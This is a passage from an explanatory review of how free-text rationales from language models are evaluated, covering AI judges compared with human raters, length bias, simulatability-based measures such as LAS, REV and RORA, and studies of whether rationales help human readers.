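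Li and colleagues then trained a model made of decision trees to predict people's preferences from the attribute scores. They used SHAP, a method based on game theory, to find out which attributes the predictions depended on. SHAP adds the attributes one at a time, measures how much each changes the prediction, and averages each attribute's effect over every possible order.

For example, suppose a predictor with no scores gives a rationale a 50% chance of winning. The chance rises to 70% with only the correctness score, 60% with only the completeness score, and 75% with both. Correctness adds 20 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 17.5 points. The value for completeness is 7.5 points, and the two values add up to the full 25-point increase.

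Li and colleagues name correctness, plausibility and completeness as the leading predictors of which rationale wins. They list the five most influential attributes for each of eight combinations of dataset and scorer, counting the human annotators as one scorer. Correctness appears in all eight lists, completeness in seven and plausibility in five. Informativeness also appears in seven, but in two of them a higher score made a rationale less likely to win. The effect of conciseness also changed direction between lists.

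These results describe the predictor, so they apply to people only if it predicts their choices well. The attributes also overlap. A judge that rates a rationale well overall may score it highly on every attribute, and SHAP then divides the credit between scores that carry much the same information. Still, the strong result for correctness is reassuring, because people might have been choosing on style alone.

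The attribute scores also allow separate rankings of the models. Chatbot Arena has used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a model gains points for winning a comparison and gains more for beating a highly rated opponent. If two models have ratings A and B, the first should win with probability:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time. Li and colleagues calculated a separate rating for each attribute, counting the model with the higher score on that attribute as the winner.

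GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1 took the top three places on both datasets, much as they did in the human rankings. But a single rating would not show that Claude v1 did poorly on repetition, or that GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4 on arithmetic accuracy and self-consistency on MT-Bench. The models are now several generations old, so the method is more interesting than the ranking.

The study is also limited to mathematics and logic, and its human scores came from three of its authors, who did not report how well they agreed. The AI judges made serious mistakes. In one example, GPT-4o gave a perfect score on all twelve attributes to a solution with an algebra error and a wrong answer. It gave the competing response, which only restated the problem, a perfect score on six, including conciseness, self-consistency and grammar. Averaging the attributes would therefore give considerable credit to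 a vacuous rationale.

### Do AI judges agree with people?

The simplest test of an AI judge is how often it agrees with a human rater, but the result can be misleading when almost everything passes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each pass 95 of 100 rationales and fail five, with no overlap between the ones they fail. They agree on 90 of the 100. Two raters who each passed 95% at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa is slightly below zero.

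*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) examines explanations of why computer programs fail. Twelve people with a background in software engineering judged 24 explanations, giving each a pass or fail on four criteria. Three AI judges (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) did the same. The researchers conclude that AI judges can reliably replace people on the first three criteria in the table, but not on brevity.

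| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by AI judges | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% | 84.9% | 0.09 |
| Explains the cause clearly | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 0.00 |
| Suggests a useful next step | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 0.06 |
| Is brief | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% | 56.7% | 0.03 |

The last two columns, which are derived from the others, undermine that conclusion. Agreement was close to the level expected by chance on every criterion. Grok judged that every explanation suggested a useful next step, so it agreed with people 90.3% of the time without distinguishing between the explanations.

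*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) warns, however, that kappa becomes unstable when most items get the same rating. A set of 24 explanations, most of them good, therefore probably can't show whether the judges would recognise a bad one.

Porbeck and colleagues have other evidence that the judges' scores are informative. They asked the models to repair the faulty programs and compared the results with the explanations' total scores, which combined the judges' verdicts with two automatic checks. In the largest set of tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, 89.1% of repairs succeeded with explanations scoring in the top quarter, 34.1% with those in the bottom quarter, and 50.0% with no explanation. Some of the gap between the top and bottom quarters may arise because some faults are easier both to explain and to repair.

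**Disagreement about trust.** Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, studied whether quantization harms self-explanations. Quantization makes a model cheaper to run by storing its parameters less precisely. In a user study, 48 people rated explanations from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and coherence, and they agreed fairly well with one another (α = 0.71). Three AI judges then rated explanations of the same examples.

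The trustworthiness scores given by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had a Pearson correlation of 0.862. Pearson correlation also runs from −1 to 1, but it measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Gemma 3 27B's scores had almost no correlation with those of either model (0.012 and −0.088). The three judges agreed much more about coherence.

None of the AI judges' scores correlated significantly with people's scores. The highest correlation was 0.507, for DeepSeek-R1 on trustworthiness, with a p-value of 0.093. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong would appear about 9% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%.

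The reported p-values are consistent with a comparison of only twelve averages, one for each model version tested. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the result doesn't show that the judges are useless. A clearer problem is that DeepSeek-R1 scored the versions so highly that it had little room to tell good explanations from better ones. Its average trustworthiness ratings for the twelve versions ranged from 4.21 to 5.00, with five versions getting a perfect average, while people's ranged from 2.55 to 3.51.

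**Expert knowledge.** *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) compared AI judges with a legal expert. The rationales were passages from ten European Court of Human Rights cases, so they were closer to highlights than to free text. Two automatic methods and a second expert each selected passages from every case, giving 30 sets. The first expert judged whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient to reach that finding.

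On sufficiency, kappa with the expert was 0.40 for Llama 3.1 70B (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71) and −0.03 for Gemma 2 27B (−0.35 to 0.31). Llama probably did better than chance, but 30 sets are too few to estimate by how much.

Researchers can test judges without relying on human opinion by damaging good rationales and checking whether the judges notice. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 maths solutions in which people had approved every step, and replaced one step in each with an illogical one. Three AI judges caught between 82.7% and 94.7% of the replacements. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most, but it also rejected 29.6% of the correct steps.

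The judges were worse at noticing missing steps. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution, the average completeness score was still about 3 out of 4. They suggest that judges mistake a smooth text for a complete one. Some of the deleted steps may have been easy to infer, but probably not most of them.

The most favourable result, a Spearman correlation of 0.693 between AI and human ratings, comes from *XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026). Its AI judge assessed the output of methods such as SHAP, often shown as charts or tables, rather than free-text rationales. Differences between such formats may be easier to recognise than differences between two paragraphs of fluent prose.

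### Longer explanations score higher

Both people and AI judges tend to rate longer explanations higher. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, asked 216 people and 14 AI judges to rate a language model's explanations of film recommendations. People saw 100 of the explanations. Raters scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as whether it helped them understand why they saw the recommendation.

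The Spearman correlation between word count and rating was 0.458 for people and 0.506 for the AI judges. Both groups also gave higher ratings to text that was harder to read. These correlations don't prove that length itself raised the ratings, because the longer explanations often contained more information. The shortest were single sentences based only on the path the recommender had followed from a film the user had watched to the one it recommended.

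Those short explanations were the only ones in the user study based on the system's actual reason for the recommendation, and both people and AI judges rated them lowest. People gave them an average of 3.12. They gave their highest average, 3.63, to explanations that invented the user's tastes and were written without any information about the user's history or how the recommender worked. The AI judges ranked these second of five. Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that neither group reliably detects false content and recommend checking accuracy separately. Participants were imagining themselves as the user, which may have made the invented tastes harder to notice.

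Human raters agreed even less in this study than in the GPT-3 study, with alpha ranging from 0.043 to 0.111 depending on the type of explanation. Among the AI judges, alpha averaged 0.213 for large open models and 0.025 for small ones.

The AI judges agreed more about order than about exact scores. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau between AI judges was 0.662, so they ordered about five pairs the same way for every one they ordered differently. A team choosing between designs could make some use of such a ranking, but much of the agreement may come from a shared preference for longer text.

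The study of program failures supports this, since the AI judges rated far more explanations as brief than people did. Developers who use these judges to select explanations, or to train models to write them, should therefore expect longer explanations unless they control for length.

### What a rater can see

A rater can judge some of the twelve attributes from the rationale alone, spotting bad grammar, repetition or a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject. To judge source consistency and informativeness, the rater also needs to see the question. Completeness is harder to judge because the rater has to work out which steps the rationale should include.

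Checking whether a rationale is correct takes knowledge or calculation. Even a rater capable of checking may not do so if the rationale reads well, as GPT-4o's perfect scores for the faulty algebra show. Plausibility is the easiest quality to measure because it is the rater's own impression, but this also means that the score depends as much on the rater as on the rationale.

Faithfulness is different because raters can't detect it however well they know the subject, as the martial arts rationale about Chuck Norris showed. Two models could write the same rationale when only one of them had used it to reach its answer, and a rater who sees only the text would have to give both the same score.

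Wiegreffe and colleagues found evidence of this problem in GPT-3, which could explain answers it had not chosen as well as those it had. The study of legal cases shows the opposite mismatch, in which passages may reflect what the classifier used but give a lawyer no good reason for the outcome. One automatic method selected passages that strongly affected the classifier's prediction and scored highest on two tests of faithfulness. The expert found its selections neither supportive nor sufficient in seven of ten cases, often because they were meaningless fragments.

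AI judges will still score faithfulness when prompted to. In the algebra example, the reason GPT-4o gave for its perfect score was that the rationale used the equations in the question, which is a point about groundedness. Mittal and Arike likewise use "faithfulness" for the validity and completeness of the written steps, and distinguish this from a match with the model's internal computation. These scores can be useful, but they don't show what led the model to its answer. A reward model that is given only the text has the same limitation.

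## How much does the rationale say beyond restating the answer?

A vacuous rationale such as "Chuck Norris is a person who could ride a horse" supports the right answer but adds nothing to it. The GPT-3 study showed that crowdworkers' approval of a rationale is a poor guide to whether it adds new information, so researchers have built several automatic measures, most of them based on simulatability.

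### Why restating the answer scores well

Simulatability is the accuracy that a simulator gains by reading the rationale r as well as the question x:

Simulatability = accuracy(x, r) − accuracy(x)

Suppose a simulator gets 60 of 100 yes/no questions right from the questions alone, and 75 right when it also reads a good explanation of each answer. The gain of 15 points is the explanations' score. Replacing every explanation with "The answer is yes" or "The answer is no" would let the simulator get all 100 right, raising the score to 40 points, the highest possible.

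Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, pointed out that a simulator can succeed regardless of the explanation's quality, either by guessing the answer from the question or because the explanation states the answer (label leakage). Subtracting accuracy(x), the simulator's accuracy given only the question, corrects for guessing but not for leakage.

Hase and colleagues estimated how common leakage is by having a T5 model predict the label from the explanation without the question. It predicted correctly for about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI. Some correct predictions were probably luck, since each question had only three options, but leakage is clearly common in explanations that people write.

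Giving away the answer isn't necessarily a fault in a rationale. One CoS-E question asks in which Spanish-speaking North American country you can get a great cup of coffee. The explanation that Mexico is one of the largest coffee producers gives away the answer, but it also supplies a relevant fact. A good measure should give credit only for the fact.

### How many human rationales add anything?

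*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) examined how often human-written rationales supply background knowledge. Crowdworkers compared the CoS-E and ECQA rationales for 120 commonsense questions. By majority vote, 85.8% of the ECQA rationales added background knowledge that could help someone answer, compared with 30.0% of the CoS-E rationales. ECQA rationales also gave away the answer more often (83.3% against 43.3%), so rationales that add knowledge often give away the answer too.

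One of the researchers then sorted all 1,221 rationales in the CoS-E development set by hand.

| | Gives away the answer | Does not give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge | 82 (6.7%) | 59 (4.8%) |
| Adds none | 547 (44.8%) | 533 (43.7%) |

The researcher judged that 88.5% of the CoS-E rationales added no background knowledge. One of them, for a question about where to find a cheap book, reads "discount shop retail shop", and another reads "This word is most relevant". The crowdworkers had been more generous, crediting 30.0% of the rationales with background knowledge, compared with the researcher's 11.5%. What counts as new depends partly on who is judging, but both found that most CoS-E rationales add no background knowledge.

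In another comparison, Sun and colleagues wrote vacuous rationales and asked crowdworkers whether they would use the original rationale or the vacuous one to explain the answer to someone who lacked the background. For CoS-E, the crowdworkers rejected both 92% of the time. For ECQA, they chose the original 73% of the time, the vacuous version 9%, and neither 14%.

These differences matter when a model acts as the simulator. Sun and colleagues trained T5 to answer commonsense questions, with CoS-E rationales attached to 5% of the training questions. In testing, it was right 89.0% of the time when the rationale only gave away the answer, but 59.9% of the time when the rationale added background knowledge without giving away the answer. A measure that depends on accuracy would therefore rank a rationale that only gives away the answer, such as "discount shop retail shop", above one that helps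 explain it.

The paper presents the 59.9% as a 47% improvement over a model without rationales, which scored 40.7%. This is misleading because the comparison model was given rationales during the test, though it was not trained with them. Adding them lowered its accuracy on the whole test set from 57.0% to 46.1%, so much of the apparent improvement may come from familiarity with the format. Also, only 59 test questions had rationales of this kind.

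A separate test on QuaRTz shows more cleanly that a rationale can help a simulator considerably without leaking the label. QuaRTz pairs questions about relationships between quantities with general statements that don't reveal the answer. For example, a question about boxes of bricks and feathers is paired with the statement that a given volume of a denser substance is heavier. T5 was right 70.9% of the time without these statements, and 81.5% when it had them in both training and testing.

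### Two early corrections

Rationale Quality, the measure that Wiegreffe and colleagues used, has the same form as simulatability but asks the simulator for the gold label y*:

Rationale Quality = accuracy in predicting y* from (x, r) − accuracy in predicting y* from x

They chose the gold label because they were adding noise to the models' inputs, and at high noise levels the predicted labels degenerated so badly that a simulator often couldn't predict them. One of the researchers scored 60 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic measure on 82.5% of them.

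The choice also changes what the score means. If a model answers wrongly and explains its wrong answer clearly, the explanation makes the simulator less likely to predict the gold label, and the score falls. On the later version of CoS-E, human rationales scored 19.1 points, while those of the joint model, which produced an answer and a rationale together, scored −6.1. The joint model's rationales could have received this negative score even if they accurately represented its answers. Rationale Quality also doesn't correct for leakage.

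Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), from Hase and colleagues, keeps the model's predicted label as the target and tries to correct for leakage. Each rationale receives a score d, which is 1 if it turns the simulator's wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. A rationale counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the label from the rationale alone. The formula then gives the two groups equal weight:

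LAS = ½ × (average d for leaking rationales + average d for non-leaking rationales)

With this correction, rationales that make the answer obvious no longer get the highest scores. On e-SNLI, the simulator could use one model's explanations to predict that model's answers 99.97% of the time, but the explanations' LAS was only 4.3 points, about the same as for human explanations.

Equal weighting can make the score unstable. If 970 of 1,000 rationales leak, each of the remaining 30 counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. If all 1,000 leak, the formula divides by zero.

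It also solves only part of the original problem, because within the leaking group, d still compares a simulator that has been given the answer with one that has not. A rationale that says only "The answer is yes" gets full credit in that group whenever the simulator would have predicted "no" without it.

Hase and colleagues checked LAS by acting as simulators themselves on 600 examples. Their judgments of which rationales leaked had a Spearman correlation of 0.53 with the model's, but their scores for individual rationales correlated at only 0.29. Crowdworkers' quality ratings did not follow LAS. Leakage best predicted a high rating, but leaking rationales were rated only 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale for CoS-E and 0.19 higher for e-SNLI. Hase and colleagues also tried a related score as a training reward, which lowered leakage in some settings but significantly improved LAS in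 only one of four comparisons with their more stable training method.

### REV and the vacuous baseline

In REV, Chen and colleagues compare each rationale with a vacuous one for the same question and answer to measure what the original rationale adds. Their measure is based on conditional V-information, which builds on ordinary information theory.

If a model gives the correct label probability p, the label's surprisal is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The average surprisal over many questions measures how uncertain the model is about the labels. A text carries information about the labels if adding it to the model's input lowers this uncertainty.

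Classical information theory assumes an ideal reader with unlimited computing power, for whom a rationale in an unbroken code is as informative as the same rationale in plain English. V-information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, counts only the information that a chosen family of models, V, can use. The uncertainty that remains after reading a text b is the lowest average surprise that any model f in the family can achieve:

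H(Y | B) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[b](y)

Conditional V-information is the further drop in uncertainty when the model also reads the rationale:

I(R → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | R, B)

In REV, b is the vacuous rationale. Chen and colleagues trained two evaluators, one that predicts the label from b alone (g′) and one that predicts it from b and the rationale together (g). The score for a single rationale is:

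REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

One of their questions is where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh. The label is "refrigerator", and the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Suppose g′ takes this sentence as input and gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.50. The probability can be below 1 because the input doesn't include the original question, so g′ has to infer which part of the sentence is the answer. The table lists three invented rationales with invented probabilities from g, and it uses natural logarithms.

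| Rationale | Probability of "refrigerator" | REV |
|---|---|---|
| Cold slows the growth of mould, and a refrigerator is cold. | 0.80 | log(0.80 ÷ 0.50) = 0.47 |
| Mushrooms stay fresh in the refrigerator. | 0.50 | log(0.50 ÷ 0.50) = 0 |
| A cellar is cool and dark. | 0.20 | log(0.20 ÷ 0.50) = −0.92 |

A positive score means the rationale adds information that supports the label, zero means it adds none, and a negative score means it supports a different label. A dataset's score is the average of its rationales' scores.

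Chen and colleagues tested REV on 230 ECQA questions, each with a human rationale and three written by T5 under different conditions. Crowdworkers rated the human rationales most informative, followed by those T5 wrote when given the gold label, those it wrote after its own answer, and those it wrote before its answer. REV ranked them in the same order. LAS and Rationale Quality swapped the last two and also gave high scores to vacuous rationales.

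REV is less convincing on individual rationales than on averages. Asked what happens if you do housework all day, T5 answered "get tired" and explained, "it's likely to happen if you are getting tired". This explanation adds nothing to the answer, but it scored 1.36. The false statement "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 as a reason for parking in a driveway, nearly as much as the human rationale (0.48). Across 250 questions, sentences that contained the right label but were picked without regard to the question averaged 0.26, against 1.14 for human rationales.

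Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, identified a more basic problem. The vacuous rationale contains the answer, so on a yes/no question it may be enough to predict the label. If g′ already gives the right label a probability of 0.99, even a perfect rationale can score no more than 0.01.

A rationale that repeated the question scored 0.436 on REV, higher than any average REV score in the paper's two main comparisons. This is probably because the evaluator's input doesn't otherwise include the question. Comparing the question with the vacuous rationale shows which words are the answer.

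### Training an evaluator to ignore the answer

RORA's evaluators always see the question, and their training discourages them from using words that give away the answer. Jiang and colleagues do this in three stages:

1. They train a small, simple model to predict the label from the rationale alone. A model this simple can't follow an argument, so it relies on giveaway words. A method called integrated gradients estimates how much each word contributed to its predictions, and the researchers average the results over the dataset to find the leaking words.
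2. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible label, producing one version of the dataset per label. The gold labels stay the same. "The answer is True" may become "The answer is False" beside a question whose gold label is still "True", while a fact such as "People can ride horses" should survive unchanged.
3. They train an evaluator on all these versions together, with a penalty for relying on patterns that hold in some versions but not in others.

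The penalty comes from a method called invariant risk minimisation. If Lₑ is the evaluator's error on version e of the dataset, training minimises:

Σₑ [ Lₑ(Φ) + λ‖∇w Lₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with w = 1

Here Φ is the evaluator and w is a multiplier on its output. The second term is a penalty, which is large if rescaling the output would reduce the error on one version. That would mean the evaluator does not suit all the versions equally well. The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty.

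The final score compares this evaluator with a baseline, Θ, that sees only the question:

RORA = average of [ log pΦ(y | x, r) − log pΘ(y | x) ]

Deleting the leaking words would be simpler, but the gaps they leave can be clues too. In English, a gap before the main verb often means the missing word was "not". Training the evaluator on a mix of original and blanked-out rationales doesn't work either, because it can learn to use the answer where it appears and the facts where it doesn't.

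**Human facts and planted answers.** Jiang and colleagues tested the measure on StrategyQA with four kinds of rationale: human-written facts, those facts plus the answer, a vacuous statement combining the question and answer, and the answer alone. For the question about Chuck Norris, the human-written facts were "Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses." The scales differ between columns, so scores are comparable only within a column.

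| Rationale | RORA | Rationale Quality | LAS | REV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.115 | 0.138 | 0.024 | −0.038 |
| Facts plus answer | 0.119 | 0.406 | Undefined | 0.145 |
| Vacuous statement | 0.043 | 0.376 | 0.131 | −0.005 |
| Answer only | 0.038 | 0.406 | Undefined | 0.147 |

Only RORA scored the facts about the same with and without the answer, and well above the two empty rationales. Under Rationale Quality, "The answer is True" scored nearly three times as high as the facts. It exactly matched the score for the facts plus the answer, probably because the simulator was right every time in both cases. LAS was undefined for both because every rationale leaked the answer. REV scored the bare answer higher than the facts.

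The special training accounts for RORA's advantage. When Jiang and colleagues removed it and used an ordinary evaluator, the answer-only rationales scored 0.673. The maximum score on a yes/no question where both answers seem equally likely is log 2, or 0.693, so stating the answer removed nearly all the uncertainty. The facts scored almost the same with both kinds of evaluator (0.121 and 0.115).

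Four models also wrote rationales for 229 StrategyQA questions after seeing the correct answers. Three crowdworkers scored each rationale from −1 (didn't support the answer) to 3 (added sufficient information).

| Writer | Human score | RORA | Rationale Quality | LAS | REV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 0.283 | 0.316 | 0.161 | −0.066 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.32 | 0.253 | 0.311 | 0.215 | −0.083 |
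| Llama 2 7B | 1.16 | 0.100 | 0.121 | 0.084 | −0.035 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.39 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.027 | −0.013 |

RORA and Rationale Quality both ranked the writers in the same order as people did. LAS swapped the top two, and REV put the weakest model first. This comparison gives little reason to prefer RORA over Rationale Quality, but RORA has the advantage of resisting planted answers.

On individual rationales, RORA's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.36 with human scores, compared with 0.05 for REV's. RORA's scores therefore account for only about 13% of the variation in human scores. That may be enough to compare models over hundreds of questions, but it is too weak to decide whether a particular rationale is informative.

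Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern on ECQA, a dataset of commonsense questions. The human rationales scored 1.30 without the answer added and 1.33 with it, while vacuous statements scored 0.325 and bare answers 0.025. The CoS-E rationales scored 0.398, only a little above the vacuous statements, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that most CoS-E rationales add no background knowledge.

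The high score for ECQA may still include some leakage. ECQA rationales explain the correct option first and then reject the others, and models can learn this order. When Sun and colleagues trained T5 with unshuffled ECQA rationales on 5% of the questions, its accuracy was 93.9% on rationales in their original order and 76.7% when the sentences were shuffled. RORA edits words but does not reorder sentences, so it might not remove this clue completely.

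### When the bare answer is supposed to win

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, proposed a way to test the measures themselves. They were interested in whether a rationale is consistent with the model's predicted label, and they set out three axioms for a good measure of this:

1. The predicted label, used as its own rationale, should receive the highest score, because nothing is more consistent with a label than the label itself.
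2. The score should stay about the same when someone rewords the rationale without changing its meaning, and should change when the meaning changes.
3. The score for the label as its own rationale should not depend on how accurate the model is.

None of the existing types of measure satisfied all three. On e-SNLI, the predicted label scored an average of −1.7 on a measure of the same type as Rationale Quality, and the score varied widely between training runs. The predicted label scored only 9.1 points on a measure similar to LAS but without the leakage adjustment.

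Chan and colleagues blame pretraining, the training on large amounts of text that simulators receive before they learn the task. A pretrained simulator can often predict the answer from the question, so the rationale can do little to improve its accuracy. If the simulator is right 90% of the time without the rationale, even giving it the answer can raise its accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

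The same problem probably explains the failures on the third axiom. For the measure similar to LAS, the label's score on e-SNLI differed by 33.0 points between questions the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. A simulator can often guess a correct answer unaided, but it needs more help to predict a mistake.

That measure also did badly on the second axiom. Changing the meaning of the label moved its score by only 5.2 points on e-SNLI, compared with 40.5 for the measure that used gold labels.

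Chan and colleagues therefore trained simulators without pretraining. The predicted label then scored 54.8 points on e-SNLI, and the gap between correctly and incorrectly answered questions shrank to 1.9 points. On the second axiom, the new measure did best on e-SNLI, but the measure using gold labels did better on both versions of CoS-E.

An experiment with five volunteers was meant to recreate the effect in people. The volunteers predicted answers to 50 CoS-E questions, once in plain English and once with every letter shifted one place along the alphabet ("hello" became "ifmmp"), which was intended to stop them from using what they already knew. Seeing the label raised their accuracy by 71.6 points with the coded text and 51.6 points with plain English.

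The first axiom contradicts the aim of REV and RORA, since it gives the highest score to a rationale that contains only the answer. FRAME can show whether a measure detects agreement between a rationale and a label, but a measure that passes would be a poor test of new information. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the label gives very little information about anyone's reasoning, and they recommend that future work move beyond this kind of consistency.

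### New to whom, and true or false?

REV and RORA both measure what a rationale adds for a particular trained evaluator. Chen and colleagues found that different evaluators ranked four sources of rationales in the same order but gave them different scores. REV's evaluators are also trained on human rationales, so poor training data can make REV a poor measure. RORA requires someone to choose settings such as λ. Its results were stable over a fairly wide range, but when λ rose above 100, the evaluator began to ignore useful content as well, and scores fell towards zero.

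A more capable evaluator would not necessarily measure rationale quality better. If an evaluator gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 from the question alone, the most a rationale can score under RORA is −log 0.98, or 0.02. A current model would answer many of these commonsense questions correctly without a rationale, so a rationale that taught a person something important could score almost nothing. The main RORA results avoid this problem partly because they use a small version of T5, which is much less able to answer the questions unaided.

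These results are also dated, since the most capable model whose rationales Jiang and colleagues scored was GPT-4, which is several generations old. By 2025, Li and colleagues were using AI judges to score informativeness directly. This is much more convenient because it doesn't require a new evaluator for each dataset, but such a judge has no built-in protection against leakage, and GPT-4o gave generous scores to a mere restatement of the problem.

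All these measures need a label to predict. RORA needs more than the others because it creates a version of the rationale for every possible label. This is easy when the labels are "true" and "false". On ECQA, where the options change from question to question, Jiang and colleagues had to use a different kind of model to detect leaks. A medical treatment plan or a long piece of computer code has no short list of alternatives, so it is hard to see how RORA would apply to an explanation of one.

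REV can give a high score to a rationale for a wrong answer if the rationale is informative. Chen and colleagues applied it to chains of thought from GPT-3 and LaMDA, an early Google model, on commonsense questions. GPT-3 was right 77% of the time and LaMDA 59%, but their average REV scores were similar (0.92 and 0.99). For each model, rationales for wrong answers scored about as well as those for right ones. This follows from REV's definition, and Chen and colleagues recommend using REV alongside accuracy.

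RORA doesn't measure factual accuracy either, and the crowdworkers who validated it were told to ignore whether the explanations were true. The false claim that Chuck Norris won an Olympic medal in show jumping would probably score well on both measures, because it adds information that strongly supports "yes".

A high score also doesn't establish that the information influenced the model. RORA and Rationale Quality don't use the model's predicted label. LAS does, but it involves predicting an answer the model has already given, which is easier than predicting its answer to a different question. Even under LAS, a rationale can score well by making a strong case for the model's answer using reasons the model never used.

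## Does the rationale help the person who reads it?

REV and RORA measure what a rationale adds for a trained model. A person may already know the facts in it, fail to follow the argument or believe it when it is wrong, so researchers have also tested rationales on people. They have mostly studied whether a rationale helps readers answer a question or notice that a model has answered wrongly. In a recent study, researchers instead examined whether an explanation could help someone reverse a decision that went against them.

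### Before and after reading

Joshi and colleagues applied their before-and-after method to StrategyQA and OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They chose tasks at which people were not already better than models, so people could still learn something from a rationale. Five crowdworkers answered each question before and after reading the rationale, and the researchers took the majority answer each time.

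| Outcome | Before reading | After reading | Share on StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Wrong | Right | 17.8% |
| Not useful | Right or wrong | Wrong | 35.0% |
| Unsure | Right | Right | 47.2% |

Even the 17.8% may be too high, because changing a wrong answer to a yes/no question always produces the right one, so a rationale that only makes readers doubt themselves can count as useful. On OpenBookQA, 15.3% of the rationales were useful and 54.9% were not.

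The rationales came from GPT-3 and from two T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The smaller T5 model answered StrategyQA questions most accurately (67.0%), but only 15.1% of its rationales were useful and 44.1% were not. GPT-3 was right less often (60.0%), yet 20.3% of its rationales were useful and only 25.8% were not. All three models are many generations old, so these percentages don't indicate how current models would perform.

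The same mismatch appeared on individual questions. Theil's U measures how much knowing one categorical variable reduces uncertainty about another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). U was about 0.035 between the correctness of the model's answer and the usefulness of its rationale. Similarity to a human-written rationale, measured with BERTScore, was almost as poor an indicator of usefulness.

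Crowdworkers also checked the StrategyQA rationales for eight properties, such as grammar, factual accuracy and new information. No single property or pair of properties was enough to predict usefulness. Rationales with a particular set of six were slightly more likely to be useful. The six did not include support for the model's own label, which makes sense because that label may be wrong. Such support would still raise a simulatability score that uses the predicted label.

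### Does the reader learn anything?

A reader can get the right answer because the rationale gives it away. Joshi and colleagues tested readers on related questions, which GPT-3 wrote and people checked, to find out whether the readers had learned something they could use elsewhere.

| Type of new question | Original question | New question |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | Was Iggy Pop named after his father? (Yes) | Was Iggy Pop's name derived from his father? (Yes) |
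| Opposite answer | Can the Moscow Kremlin fit inside Disney Land? (Yes) | Is the Moscow Kremlin bigger than Disney Land? (No) |
| Similar reasoning | Can vitamin C rich fruits be bad for health? (Yes) | Can oranges be bad for health? (Yes) |

People answered each new question, read the rationale for the original question, and then answered the new one again. Useful rationales raised their accuracy, while "not useful" ones often lowered it. Rationales in the "unsure" group did about as well as useful ones on rephrased and opposite-answer questions, but worse on questions that needed similar reasoning.

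The opposite-answer questions are the best check for leakage, because a reader who remembers only "yes" will get them wrong. The similar-reasoning questions require less reasoning than their name suggests. For example, the rationale about vitamin C already mentions that oranges can wear down tooth enamel, so the reader can answer the new question without further reasoning.

This experiment led to an automatic score, GEN-U, which replaces the human reader with two small T5 models. One answers the related questions without the rationale and the other answers them with it. Each related question i receives a score gᵢ:

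- gᵢ = 1 if the model without the rationale is wrong and the model with it is right
- gᵢ = 0 if both are right
- gᵢ = −1 if the model with the rationale is wrong

A rationale's GEN-U is the most common score among its related questions. If five questions score 1, 1, 0, −1 and 1, its GEN-U is 1. A GEN-U of 1 means the rationale is useful, 0 means unsure and −1 means not useful. Theil's U between GEN-U and the human results was 0.227, much higher than for the model's accuracy but still low.

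Joshi and colleagues then trained the smaller T5 model with a method called Quark, using GEN-U as the reward. The share of useful rationales rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share that were not useful fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. The model's own accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. The test set had about 460 questions, so the rise in useful rationales is about nine questions and could easily be due to chance. GPT-3's rationales remained more useful than the trained model's.

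### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In everyday use, people usually see a model's answer and rationale together and must decide whether to accept the answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gave an early warning about this. In the study, 80 crowdworkers judged claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Each of five groups of 16 received a different kind of help, and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT wrote any explanations they saw. The table gives the percentage of claims that people judged correctly, split by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict.

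| Help | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

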